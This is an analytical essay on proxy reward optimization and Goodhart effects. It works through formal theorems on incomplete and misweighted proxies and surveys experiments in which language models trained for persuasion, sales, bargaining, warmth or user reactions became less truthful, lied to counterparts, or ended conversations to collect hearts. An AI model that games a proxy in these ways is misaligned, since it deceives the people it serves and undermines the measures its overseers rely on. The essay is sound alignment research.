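Both theorems assume that the agent can always trade a little of an unmentioned attribute for a little more of one in its proxy. Outside the model, attributes are often linked. A hospital needs rested nurses to treat patients, and a good teacher usually improves both a child's exam results and curiosity. If such links are strong enough, unmentioned attributes may survive the optimization or even rise with the proxy.

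### Attributes that the proxy needs

Suppose a factory has a budget of 10 to divide between making goods (x) and keeping its workers healthy (y), and each unit of health supports at most two units of goods:

x + y ≤ 10 and x ≤ 2y.

An agent that counts only goods won't take health to zero, because the factory would then make nothing. It stops lowering health at y = 3.33, where x is 6.67. Lowering health by another 0.1 would free 0.1 units of the budget but reduce the factory's maximum output by 0.2 units of goods.

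The theorems don't cover this world, because the model requires the constraint function C to rise with every attribute. To write the two limits as a single constraint, let C be the larger of x + y − 10 and x − 2y. When x − 2y is larger, C falls as y rises.

A link like this can prevent a disaster. Suppose true utility is log₂ x + log₂ y, so losing nearly all of either attribute is terrible. The best state is an even split, with a utility of 4.64, and with the link the agent leaves the person with 4.47. Without the link, the agent would push health towards zero, and true utility would fall without limit.

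The agent keeps the workers healthy only as far as this helps production. Suppose the factory buys better machines, so that each unit of health supports more goods.

| Goods that one unit of health supports | Goods | Health | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 999 | 9.99 | 0.01 | −3.32 |

The last improvement raises output by less than 1 percent and lowers true utility by 3.3 units. As production depends less on health, the outcome approaches the one the person would get if production didn't depend on health at all.

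The link also protects only the part of health that production uses. The factory needs workers who can get through a shift, but the agent gains nothing from how they feel at weekends or after they retire. If the person also values how workers feel at those times, that is another unmentioned attribute, and nothing protects it.

### One action changes many attributes

The 2020 model lets the agent move the state in any direction that the constraint permits. Real agents choose between actions, and an action usually changes many attributes at once. For example, a content platform chooses what to show people, and that choice affects both ad revenue and well-being. An agent with a single action can only move the state along one line. It needs at least as many independent actions as there are attributes to move the state in every direction.

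AI safety researchers have discussed a hopeful argument that starts from this point. Many of the things people value occur together in the states that are easy to reach, so it is hard to raise one without raising another. Raising two without a third is harder still, and the more attributes a proxy covers, the harder it is to separate them from the rest. Separating them takes a capable agent. A weak agent may be unable to do it, and can then optimize an incomplete proxy without doing much harm.

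For example, suppose true utility is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and the agent knows one useful action. Each unit of budget spent on this action adds 1 to x and 0.5 to y, so true utility rises by 1.5. Then the agent discovers another action, which adds 1.2 to x and subtracts 2 from y per unit. The agent switches because the new action scores better on the proxy, and true utility now falls by 0.8 per unit. With a budget of 10, the gain in x goes from 10 to 12, while the change in true utility goes from +15 to −8. Until the discovery, anyone watching the agent would have had good evidence that x was a safe proxy.

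A slightly better proxy would have prevented the switch. If the proxy had been x + wy, the agent would have preferred the new action only if w was below 0.08, so giving y even a tenth of its proper weight would have been enough. But if the agent later finds an action that adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, a net loss to the person of 2 per unit, it will avoid that action only if w is above about 0.36. The proxy therefore has to become more accurate as the agent discovers more powerful actions.

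On this view, people are safe as long as the actual error in a proxy stays within the amount it can safely contain. That safe margin shrinks as AI systems get better at separating the things people value, but the actual error also shrinks as methods for learning what people value improve. Which shrinks faster depends on facts about future AI systems that nobody knows yet. The number of ways something could go wrong is weak evidence of how likely it is to go wrong, so it isn't very persuasive to reply that the burden of proof lies with the optimists because safe outcomes are a narrower and more special set.

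On the hopeful argument, the theorem is true in the limit, but the limit isn't relevant to an agent of modest ability. That seems right if the attributes we value mostly rise together, but some are linked so that raising one lowers another. When coal was the only cheap source of power, for instance, even a very crude agent would have polluted the air by maximizing electricity. New actions can help in such cases, since an agent that discovers a cheaper and cleaner source will use it just because it is cheaper. So greater capability doesn't always make an incomplete proxy more dangerous, although the theorem's conclusion about full optimization might suggest that it does.

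### Does the model assume what it sets out to find?

Some readers have complained that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell picked a setting in which incomplete proxies were bound to cause trouble, instead of picking a realistic setting and then checking for trouble. If every attribute uses up resources, trade-offs exist by assumption. The reply, which the critics partly accept, is that the model isolates what happens to an incomplete proxy once trade-offs bind.

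The model permits improvements that require no sacrifice, and deals that benefit both sides, as long as C is below zero. One critic thinks it rules them out, and gives the example of someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason and is miserable all day, when sleeping in the bed would be better in every respect. C would be below zero in that case. But an agent that optimizes completely will bring C to zero, and on the way it has no reason to make such improvements unless they raise its proxy. Existing waste can therefore delay the person's eventual loss but not prevent it.

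The factory is a more serious problem for the model. The model assumes what economists call "free disposal": whenever a state is possible, the same state with less of one attribute is possible too. This assumption fails when production needs the attribute, however hard the agent optimizes, because the factory can't keep up its output if its workers lose their health. So the reply to the critics works for waste but not for cases where one attribute depends on another.

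### What would count as a test?

Since 2025, several groups have collected evidence from language models on how strong the links are. They train a model to do better on one quality and then measure another that the training left out. These experiments can show whether the theorem's assumptions describe trained models, but they can't refute the theorem itself, which is mathematical. A close test would use a proxy that omits something people value, optimize it until it stops rising, and check whether the omitted quality has reached its lowest possible level. None of the experiments below does all of this.

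These experiments follow earlier work on reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate an answer. As Cross and colleagues mention, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the loss from optimizing a proxy followed regular scaling laws in GPT-3 models. But a reward model can be wrong in ways that nobody chose or can list. The later experiments leave out a quality we can name, such as truthfulness, so they are more like the 2020 model.

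### Training for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages at a time, and El and Zou trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training signal depended only on the audience's choice.

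GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
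| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Truthfulness fell in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more truthful.

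The size of the effect is easy to overstate. El and Zou accurately report the first change for Qwen on social media as a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, but over 95 percent of the posts still passed the check. Their abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with a 22.3 percent increase in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the increase from Qwen, whose vote share rose only 2.4 points in that run.

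Truthfulness can also fall with almost no gain in the proxy. When El and Zou trained Qwen on the preferred sales pitches without the comments, misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, while Qwen's win rate improved by less than a tenth of a point. This differs from the theorem, in which such a loss makes a gain in the proxy possible.

The result also depends on the audience. El and Zou looked at five kinds of harmful behaviour in two models under two training methods, giving 20 comparisons for each audience. The behaviour became more common in 18 comparisons when the audience was defined by short biographies, but in only 13 when it was defined by age, income and other demographic facts. Even with the demographic audience, every trained model beat its untrained version. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased with both audiences, but disinformation in the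 election task did not change on average with the demographic audience.

Another weakness of the experiment as a test of the theorem is that the simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't punish a false claim about it. In a real market, sales depend partly on honesty, because buyers who feel cheated don't come back. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrications. They showed pairs of descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, but these people didn't receive the product either. The training also made only one pass through the data, which is far from complete optimization.

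### Does the lost quality pay for the gain?

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to language models, which in most cases tried to change the participant's political opinions. In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

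Another result from the same study counts against the impression that the system traded accuracy for persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. Persuasiveness was correlated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. For instance, 62 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent otherwise.

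One action seems to move both attributes here. Making more claims raises persuasion and lowers accuracy, but the falsehoods themselves contribute little to the persuasion. If that is right, a model that checked its claims before making them could be just as persuasive without losing accuracy. When the researchers trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion didn't measurably change. Choosing the best of a dozen replies is also fairly mild optimization, and 81 percent of claims across the whole study were accurate, so accuracy was far from its minimum.

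Bargaining is a cleaner example of an incomplete proxy, because a negotiator can profit directly from misleading the other side. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over goods such as rice and soap, giving the buyer a maximum price and the seller a minimum. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on its share of the gains from trade, and had GPT-5.2 rate its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against its own interest).

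Training the buyer lowered the average price by 45 percent of the gap between the two limits and the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the gap, depending on the algorithm, and lowered the seller's honesty by up to 0.72 points. In the more extreme case, the average price ended above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

The results were less uniform when a single model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. Under one of the two algorithms, its honesty as a seller fell by 0.24 points in the setting where neither side knew the other's limit, but its honesty as a buyer didn't measurably change. These pairs also reached fewer deals, so in some settings they made less money between them than untrained models did, which means the training didn't maximize even its own proxy. The training included a small penalty for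 moving away from the original model, and the largest fall in honesty was less than a fifth of the scale.

In some cases it is hard to identify a resource that the two qualities could be competing for. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content, then trained five models on the result. The models' error rate on questions about medicine, general facts and conspiracy theories rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question.

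A warm answer can be as true as a cold one, and the rewritten replies were meant to be equally true. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, so the damage seems to come from warmth rather than the training procedure. The researchers point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and models may have learned the same association from human writing. The link between warmth and error would then come from the training data, not from a budget. This experiment is also further from the theorem than the others, because the models imitated examples instead of maximizing a warmth score.

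### Proxies from real users

Companies can train models on reactions from real users instead of simulated ones. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The chatbot's users can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared versions that differed only in the weight on Love, using at least a million user prompts for each.

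| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of Love reactions, and the researchers generally found that Love and helpfulness were positively correlated. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent in the more heavily optimized version, and both optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. As in the example of the agent that discovers a new action, a correlation among versions that nobody had optimized for Love poorly predicted what would happen under optimization.

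Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable when the "optimization budget" is constant. This resembles the model's resource constraint, except that the scarce resource is training effort rather than something in the world, so a longer training run might relax it. Their proxy also wasn't strictly incomplete, since the reward always included helpfulness and safety. They didn't test a version that counted only Love.

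Developers have since become more careful with such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, reports that predictions of whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but that the developers still judged them unsuitable for direct optimization. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it for the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favours long answers over useful questions. The developers now use it only as one score among several when they rank candidate replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes another approach, predicting several kinds of user behaviour at once so that developers can see which ones a model is exploiting and reward or penalize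 each separately.

### Qualities that held up

Many unmentioned attributes barely move in practice, although Theorem 1 implies that every one of them ends at its floor. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training three models on 3,000 examples to make them more persuasive. Their success rate improved by around 10 percent, while their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than 0.4 points. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues also refused harmful requests about as often as before, and they did about as well on a mathematics test and on MMLU, except for the smallest model's MMLU score.

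Persuasion may require knowledge, as the factory required health, or the training may have been too light to affect knowledge. The theorem doesn't cover light training, so these results are only weak evidence against its assumptions.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a more informative example, because it also derives a condition under which an omitted quality does not fall. The models studied were trained on mathematics and programming problems and rewarded only for correct answers, which a program can check. On five sets of harmful requests, the trained models were as safe as before or safer.

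Their explanation treats a model as choosing between approaches to a request, each with its own rate of success g and rate of safety s. The training rewards success and penalizes distance from the original model, with a strength β. The best model under this objective uses each approach in proportion to its original frequency times w = e^(g/β), and the resulting change in safety is

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

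where both the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's approaches. Cho and colleagues state this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their derivation shows that it is the exact change, including its sign. If safety and success are unrelated, safety stays the same. This is plausible for mathematics, since refusing to help with a crime takes nothing away from solving an equation. If the safer approaches also succeed more often, safety can rise although nobody rewarded it.

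But whether an unmentioned attribute rises or falls can depend on how hard one optimizes. Suppose a model doing some task uses a careless approach 60 percent of the time, a careful one 39 percent, and a trick 1 percent. The careless approach succeeds in 20 percent of cases and is safe in 60 percent, the careful one succeeds in 80 percent and is safe in 95 percent, and the trick always succeeds and is never safe.

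| Strength of the penalty (β) | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 40% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.2% |

Training with a strong penalty mostly replaces carelessness with care, so success and safety rise together. If the penalty is weak, the model learns to rely on the trick, even though the original model hardly ever used it. Two qualities can therefore be correlated across most of a model's behavior but not in the behavior that scores highest. Cho and colleagues used such a penalty and stopped their own training runs early, so we can't infer from their results whether safety would persist under much stronger optimization.

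## Is it enough to name every attribute?

Both 2020 theorems concern proxies that give some attribute no weight. A person who can't measure beauty well could still give it a rough weight in the agent's objective, and the proxy would then be the badly weighted kind that Neth describes. Even a very small weight can prevent most of the damage, but in some worlds it prevents none.

### A small weight on beauty

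In the two-attribute example, let the floor of y be −100 and replace the proxy x with x + δy, where δ is a small positive number. The agent now loses δ points for each unit of beauty it gives up. At the edge of the budget, giving up a little beauty buys 2^y / 2^x times as much happiness, so the agent stops when that ratio has dropped to δ. Since 2^x + 2^y = 20, it ends at

2^x = 20/(1 + δ) and 2^y = 20δ/(1 + δ), with a true utility of log₂(400δ/(1 + δ)²).

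| Weight on beauty (δ) | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility | Shortfall from 6.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 | 4.31 | −2.34 | 1.97 | 4.67 |
| 0.001 | 4.32 | −5.65 | −1.32 | 7.97 |
| 0 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 | 102.32 |

For small δ the loss is close to log₂(1/δ) − 2, so making the weight ten times smaller adds only about 3.3 units. The loss is 4.67 units if the weight is 100 times too small, and 102 if beauty is left out. Beauty falls to −100 only if the weight is below about 4 × 10⁻³².

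Lower floors no longer make things worse either. With a weight of 0.01 the outcome is 1.97 whether the floor is −10 or minus a million, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 fails for this proxy. (A high floor can make a small weight useless. If beauty can't go below zero, any weight under 1/19 leaves it at zero, because the agent hits the floor before the weight stops it.)

However, the agent needs some measurement of beauty before it can give beauty any weight. If nobody can measure an attribute even crudely, this remedy isn't available.

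### When a small weight does nothing

Neth's straight-line world has the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y. Suppose x and y each have a floor of −100 and the proxy is again x + δy. A unit of y always trades for one unit of x, so if the first trade raises the proxy, so does every later one. For any δ below 1, the agent takes y to −100 and x to 105, and true utility is −95. For any δ above 1, it takes x to −100 and y to 105, and true utility is 110, the best possible. A weight of 1.01 is therefore enough to reach the best outcome, even though the correct weight is 2, but a weight of 0.99 is no better than leaving y out of the proxy.

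The two worlds differ in the curvature of their constraints. With powers of two, each further unit of lost beauty frees half as much as the one before, so the trade keeps getting worse for the agent until even a tiny weight on beauty outweighs the gain. With a linear constraint, each unit frees the same amount, so the trade never gets worse.

Diminishing value can keep the agent from driving an attribute to its floor, as rising cost does, but only if the proxy includes that diminishing value. In the earlier example with the constraint x + y ≤ 0 and true utility −e^(−x) − e^(−y), leaving y out of the proxy lowered true utility to about −22,026 when the floor of y was −10. If the proxy has the right curve but gives y a hundredth of its true weight, as in −e^(−x) − 0.01e^(−y), the agent stops at y = −2.3 and true utility is −10.1, compared with −2 at best. The proxy x + 0.01y is linear, so the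 agent drives y to its floor and true utility is again about −22,026. Even with the right curve, the loss grows roughly as 1/√δ as the weight δ on y shrinks, much faster than the logarithm in the first example, which was partly good luck.

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a similar example with a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) One rewards time spent on a left square, and the other rewards time spent on a right one. A robot that maximizes the probability-weighted sum goes to the square with the slightly more probable reward and stays there forever. If each reward shrinks even mildly with repeated visits, the best policy keeps returning to both squares.

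Armstrong argues more generally that small errors in the objective have small effects when the boundary of what is achievable is rounded, but are likely to push the outcome to one end when it is flat. He concludes that where a person's preferences have diminishing returns, the learning process should explicitly include those diminishing returns. One reader replied that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could bring back a milder form of the problem.

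### The worst complete proxy

Cross and colleagues ask how bad things can get when the proxy rises with every attribute the person values but may weigh those attributes in any way. They call these proxies tradeoff proxies because the proxies can disagree with true utility only about how to trade one attribute off against another. The model requires only that the possible amounts of the attributes be bounded, so attributes needn't use up resources.

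Where the 2020 model has a path, Cross and colleagues have an optimizer. This is a rule that takes a target to maximize, a starting probability distribution that leaves no part of the world out, and a number k for optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. It has to meet four conditions:

1. With zero power, the distribution stays as it was.
2. More power never lowers the expected score on the target.
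3. As power grows without limit, all the probability moves to states whose scores are close to the highest possible.
4. The expected score approaches the highest possible.

For bounded targets, the last two are equivalent. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A proxy is η-catastrophic if expected true utility ends at η or lower as power grows, for every starting distribution and every optimizer. (Here η is a level of true utility, like the u in u-costly, not the slope in Proposition 1.) A proxy that leads to this outcome under only some optimizers doesn't count, so people couldn't escape an η-catastrophic proxy by choosing the optimizer themselves.

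Call a possible state efficient if no other possible state has at least as much of every attribute and more of at least one. (States on the edge of the possible set count as possible here.) The main result, Theorem 6.1 of the paper, is then that

an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some efficient state has a true utility of η or less.

In the two-attribute example with floors at zero, the efficient states make up the whole arc. The worst are the corners, with a true utility of 4.25, the same as the agent reached when the proxy left out beauty. With floors at −100, the worst efficient state has a true utility of −95.68, which also matches the result of leaving out beauty. So if we know nothing about the weights, naming every attribute doesn't improve the worst case here.

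The theorem also covers worlds with linked attributes, such as the factory where each unit of health supports at most two units of goods. The factory's efficient states range from 10 units of health and no goods to 3.33 units of health and 6.67 of goods. Optimizing a complete proxy can't take health below 3.33, but it could leave the factory making no goods.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction has a short proof. A complete proxy always reaches its highest score at an efficient state, because a state with more of one attribute and no less of any other would score higher. Some optimizer moves toward that state, so if the proxy is η-catastrophic, true utility there must be η or less.

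For the other direction, take an efficient state s* with true utility at most η. It is enough to find a complete proxy that is maximized only at s*. Every optimizer then concentrates probability near s*, and since true utility is continuous, expected true utility approaches its value at s*.

To find such a proxy, we use the fact that no possible state except s* has at least as much of everything as s*. Suppose the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and s* is the point (2, 3). The proxy

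min(x − 2, y − 3) + 0.01(x + y)

rises with both attributes. Its first part is zero at (2, 3) and negative at every other possible state, and its second part is nowhere higher than at (2, 3), so (2, 3) is the only best state. No weighted sum could have picked out this point, because on a straight boundary a weighted sum leads to a corner or to a tie.

The same recipe fails if the boundary is exactly horizontal or vertical at s*. There, a tiny loss of one attribute yields a far larger gain in another, so the second part outweighs the first no matter how small we make the second part's factor. Cross and colleagues therefore need the long construction mentioned earlier. Its surface bends around the empty region above s*, leaving a gap that is at most half the distance to the nearest possible state and closes only at s*.

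### The restaurant

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that runs a restaurant and is supposed to look after both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Because the budget is fixed, buying cheaper ingredients lets the agent serve more meals but makes customers less satisfied. Every point on the curved edge of the possible states is efficient, including the far end, where the agent has sacrificed satisfaction completely. Optimizing some proxy that rises with both attributes therefore leads the agent to that end.

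A proxy that includes both attributes needs a strange shape to drive satisfaction to zero. Suppose the edge is a quarter circle, so that the squares of meals (m) and satisfaction (q) add up to at most 100, neither can go below zero, and true utility is m + q. The best state has 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.14. A proxy with a badly wrong weight, m + 0.1q, still leaves satisfaction at about 1, and any other positive weight would also leave some. A proxy such as m + 0.001q³ leaves none. It still rises with satisfaction, but the first units count for almost nothing and each later unit counts for more, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The agent ends at 10 meals and no satisfaction, with a true utility of 10.

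Naming every attribute is a weak requirement, because a proxy can include an attribute and still barely respond to it when it is running out. A proxy with roughly the right shape but poor weights can do much better than the theorem's worst case.

### When the outcome can be the worst possible

A proxy is catastrophic without qualification if optimizing it leads to the lowest true utility of any possible state. Cross and colleagues show that this can happen, for some choice of true utility and complete proxy, exactly when the set of possible states contains one that can't be compared with any other, meaning that every other state has more of some attribute and less of another. In their example, the possible states form a tilted rhombus. The top-left corner is best for the person and the bottom-right corner is worst, but a proxy with different weights ranks the bottom-right corner best and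 the top-left worst.

This can't happen in the worlds of the 2020 model unless only one state is possible. In those worlds, the state with every attribute at its floor is always possible, and it is worse than any efficient state. In the two-attribute example with floors at zero, that state has a true utility of 0, while optimizing a complete proxy never lowers the person's true utility below 4.25.

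Cross and colleagues call regions like the rhombus possible but not very natural, and they say the same of "sturdy" regions, where no complete proxy is guaranteed to do any harm. A rectangle is a simple sturdy region, because one corner has the most of both attributes and every complete proxy leads to it.

A complete proxy at least guarantees that the agent wastes nothing, because the agent always moves toward an efficient state. For example, it would move the person who sleeps on the floor into bed.

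### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

A complete proxy can fail because its weights are wrong, but Cross and colleagues also study proxies that match true utility on nearly every state and are badly wrong about a few. They start with a finite world in which each state has a value to the person between 0 and 1, and assume that training can guarantee that the proxy differs from these values on at most a share β of the states.

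Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Both trains can go straight, either can turn unnecessarily, or both can turn and crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to the person | Value in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states, but a full optimizer crashes the trains. In general, if the person gives no state a value of 1 and doesn't value all states equally, one disagreement between the proxy and the person is enough for catastrophe. The only guarantee that rules this out is a β so small that the proxy must be exactly right. The number of states doubles with every switch, so with 20 switches, training would have to get every one of more than a million states right.

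Perfect states offer a little protection, because if the person's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state and one other state. For instance, if both trains going straight had a value of 1, the proxy would need to be wrong about half the settings. But this depends on the model capping values at 1. If the proxy were wrong only about the crash, the crash could at best tie with the perfect state, and some optimizers would break the tie in the person's favour. If a proxy could give the crash 1.1, one error would always be enough.

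The result is harsher in a continuous world. States are points in a cube with any number of dimensions, and true utility and the proxy are both continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. The probability that the two differ by more than a tolerance α at a randomly sampled state must be less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every such true utility, however small α and β are.

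The proxy starts as a copy of true utility, with the highest and lowest values trimmed slightly, by no more than half of α. A thin spike at a state with a value of 0 raises the proxy to 1 there, and a downward spike somewhere else makes the proxy use the full range from 0 to 1. The proxy is off by more than α only on the spikes, which can be as thin as we like, and its single highest point is one of the worst states for the person.

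In a world with many dimensions, random tests can miss such a spike even if it isn't thin. A ball with a radius of 0.1 takes up a fifth of a one-dimensional world of length 1, but only about one part in four billion of a ten-dimensional world with sides of length 1, so random tests would almost never land on it.

Testing the worst state doesn't help much, because a proxy can still have a spike right next to it. If the sampling always picks the person's single worst state, no proxy can be totally catastrophic, but Cross and colleagues note that η-catastrophic ones still exist for every η above zero.

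A bound on the proxy's error in every state would be enough. If the proxy never differed from true utility by more than α, the state it rates highest would have a true utility within 2α of the maximum, because the proxy could underrate the person's best state by at most α and overrate another by at most α. Random testing, however extensive, can't establish such a bound, because the error could be larger in the states it missed.

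### Does training find the bad proxies?

These results are weaker in an important way than the 2020 theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. That theorem covers every incomplete proxy, so leaving out any attribute leads to a bad outcome if the floors are low enough. Cross and colleagues show only that at least one bad proxy passes the test, so nearly all the others could still be fine.

They themselves call the spiked proxy "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. To estimate the danger, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. We could assume that simpler functions are more likely, but we would have to tie that assumption to a real training process, because simplicity depends on the language we use to describe the functions. In a language with a one-letter command for the catastrophic proxy, that proxy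 is the simplest of all. Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make the probability of a given function as high or as low as we like.

The results also describe what happens as optimization power grows without limit, and finding a spike can take a lot of power. The table below shows the Boltzmann optimizer applied to the railway proxy from two starting points. In the first, all four settings are equally likely. In the second, the three safe settings are equally likely, and the crash is a million times less likely than each of them.

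| Optimizing power (k) | Expected true value, even start | Expected true value, crash very unlikely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the second starting point, optimization helps the person for a long time and then ruins them. Someone who stopped at 50 would have an excellent railway and no warning that optimizing further would do harm.

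*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on rewards, in which a model gradually gives more probability to answers that score above its average. If the reward is wrong only about answers that the model was very unlikely to give at the start, then for a limited time the model stays close to what it would have become with the correct reward. These answers have little effect because an answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability.

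The proof is for a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. Its guarantee holds only if the spike's starting probability is below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a thin spike would matter much in an ordinary training run. It is less reassuring about a capable agent that searches for high-scoring states after training, which may reach states that were very improbable before.

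Some disastrous errors look natural. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A system that learns from her choices can easily mistake the means for the end.

The example has three states. The person wants the agent to go from a common state, worth 0, through an unpleasant intermediate state, worth −1, to a goal worth a large amount. The agent then returns to the common state and has to stay there a long time. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each stay in the common state lasts 100 moments on average. Repeating this cycle earns the person about 0.97 per moment. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, since people choose it on the way to the goal. The cycle then earns the agent about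 1.03 points per moment, but staying in the intermediate state earns it 5. So the agent stays there, and the person gets −1 per moment, the worst possible average.

The reason is again a flat boundary. The goal can take up only a small share of the agent's time, so the achievable time shares form a very flat triangle, and turning the reward direction slightly moves the best point from one corner to another. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method for learning rewards from choices produces this kind of error if people choose with the future in mind. In the three-state example, the method leads to the worst outcome even with unlimited data.

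They prove the disaster only for this example and leave a general theorem to future work. They expect trouble where high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them. This warning is more specific and useful than the one drawn from the spike, because a designer can check an environment for these two features. Cross and colleagues draw a broader lesson and recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top share of actions instead of always taking the best one.

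## Can freezing or updating the proxy prevent the loss?

Theorem 2 describes an agent that pursues one fixed proxy forever and may change anything along the way. In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can gain if the agent cannot change the attributes the proxy leaves out, or if the person can replace the proxy as the world changes.

These results keep the compactness condition and add three assumptions. True utility must be concave, so that each equal step in the same direction adds no more utility than the one before. The constraint function must be convex, so that each such step raises it by at least as much as the one before. Both functions must be twice continuously differentiable, which rules out kinks. The two-attribute example meets all of these conditions.

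Suppose a person in that example starts with little happiness (x = 1) and a lot of beauty (y = 4). True utility is 5, and this uses 18 of the world's 20 units of resources. The agent's proxy includes only x, and y can fall to −10.

| What happens | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches the agent on | (1, 4) | 5 |
| The agent raises x with y frozen | (2, 4) | 6 |
| The agent pursues x until the two sensitivities are equal | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
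| The agent pursues x to the end | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 |

The same proxy can therefore lead to the best possible state or to a disaster, depending on when the agent stops.

### Freezing the unmentioned attributes

Proposition 2 uses a proxy that equals true utility with every unmentioned attribute fixed at its present value. As long as those attributes don't change, the proxy and true utility are equal, so any gain in one is a gain in the other. This proves the proposition without any of the extra assumptions.

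A weaker freeze that lets the agent raise the unmentioned attributes but not lower them would also work, because true utility would then gain at least as much as the proxy. This version is better when one action changes several attributes, because a strict freeze would forbid an action that increases both happiness and beauty.

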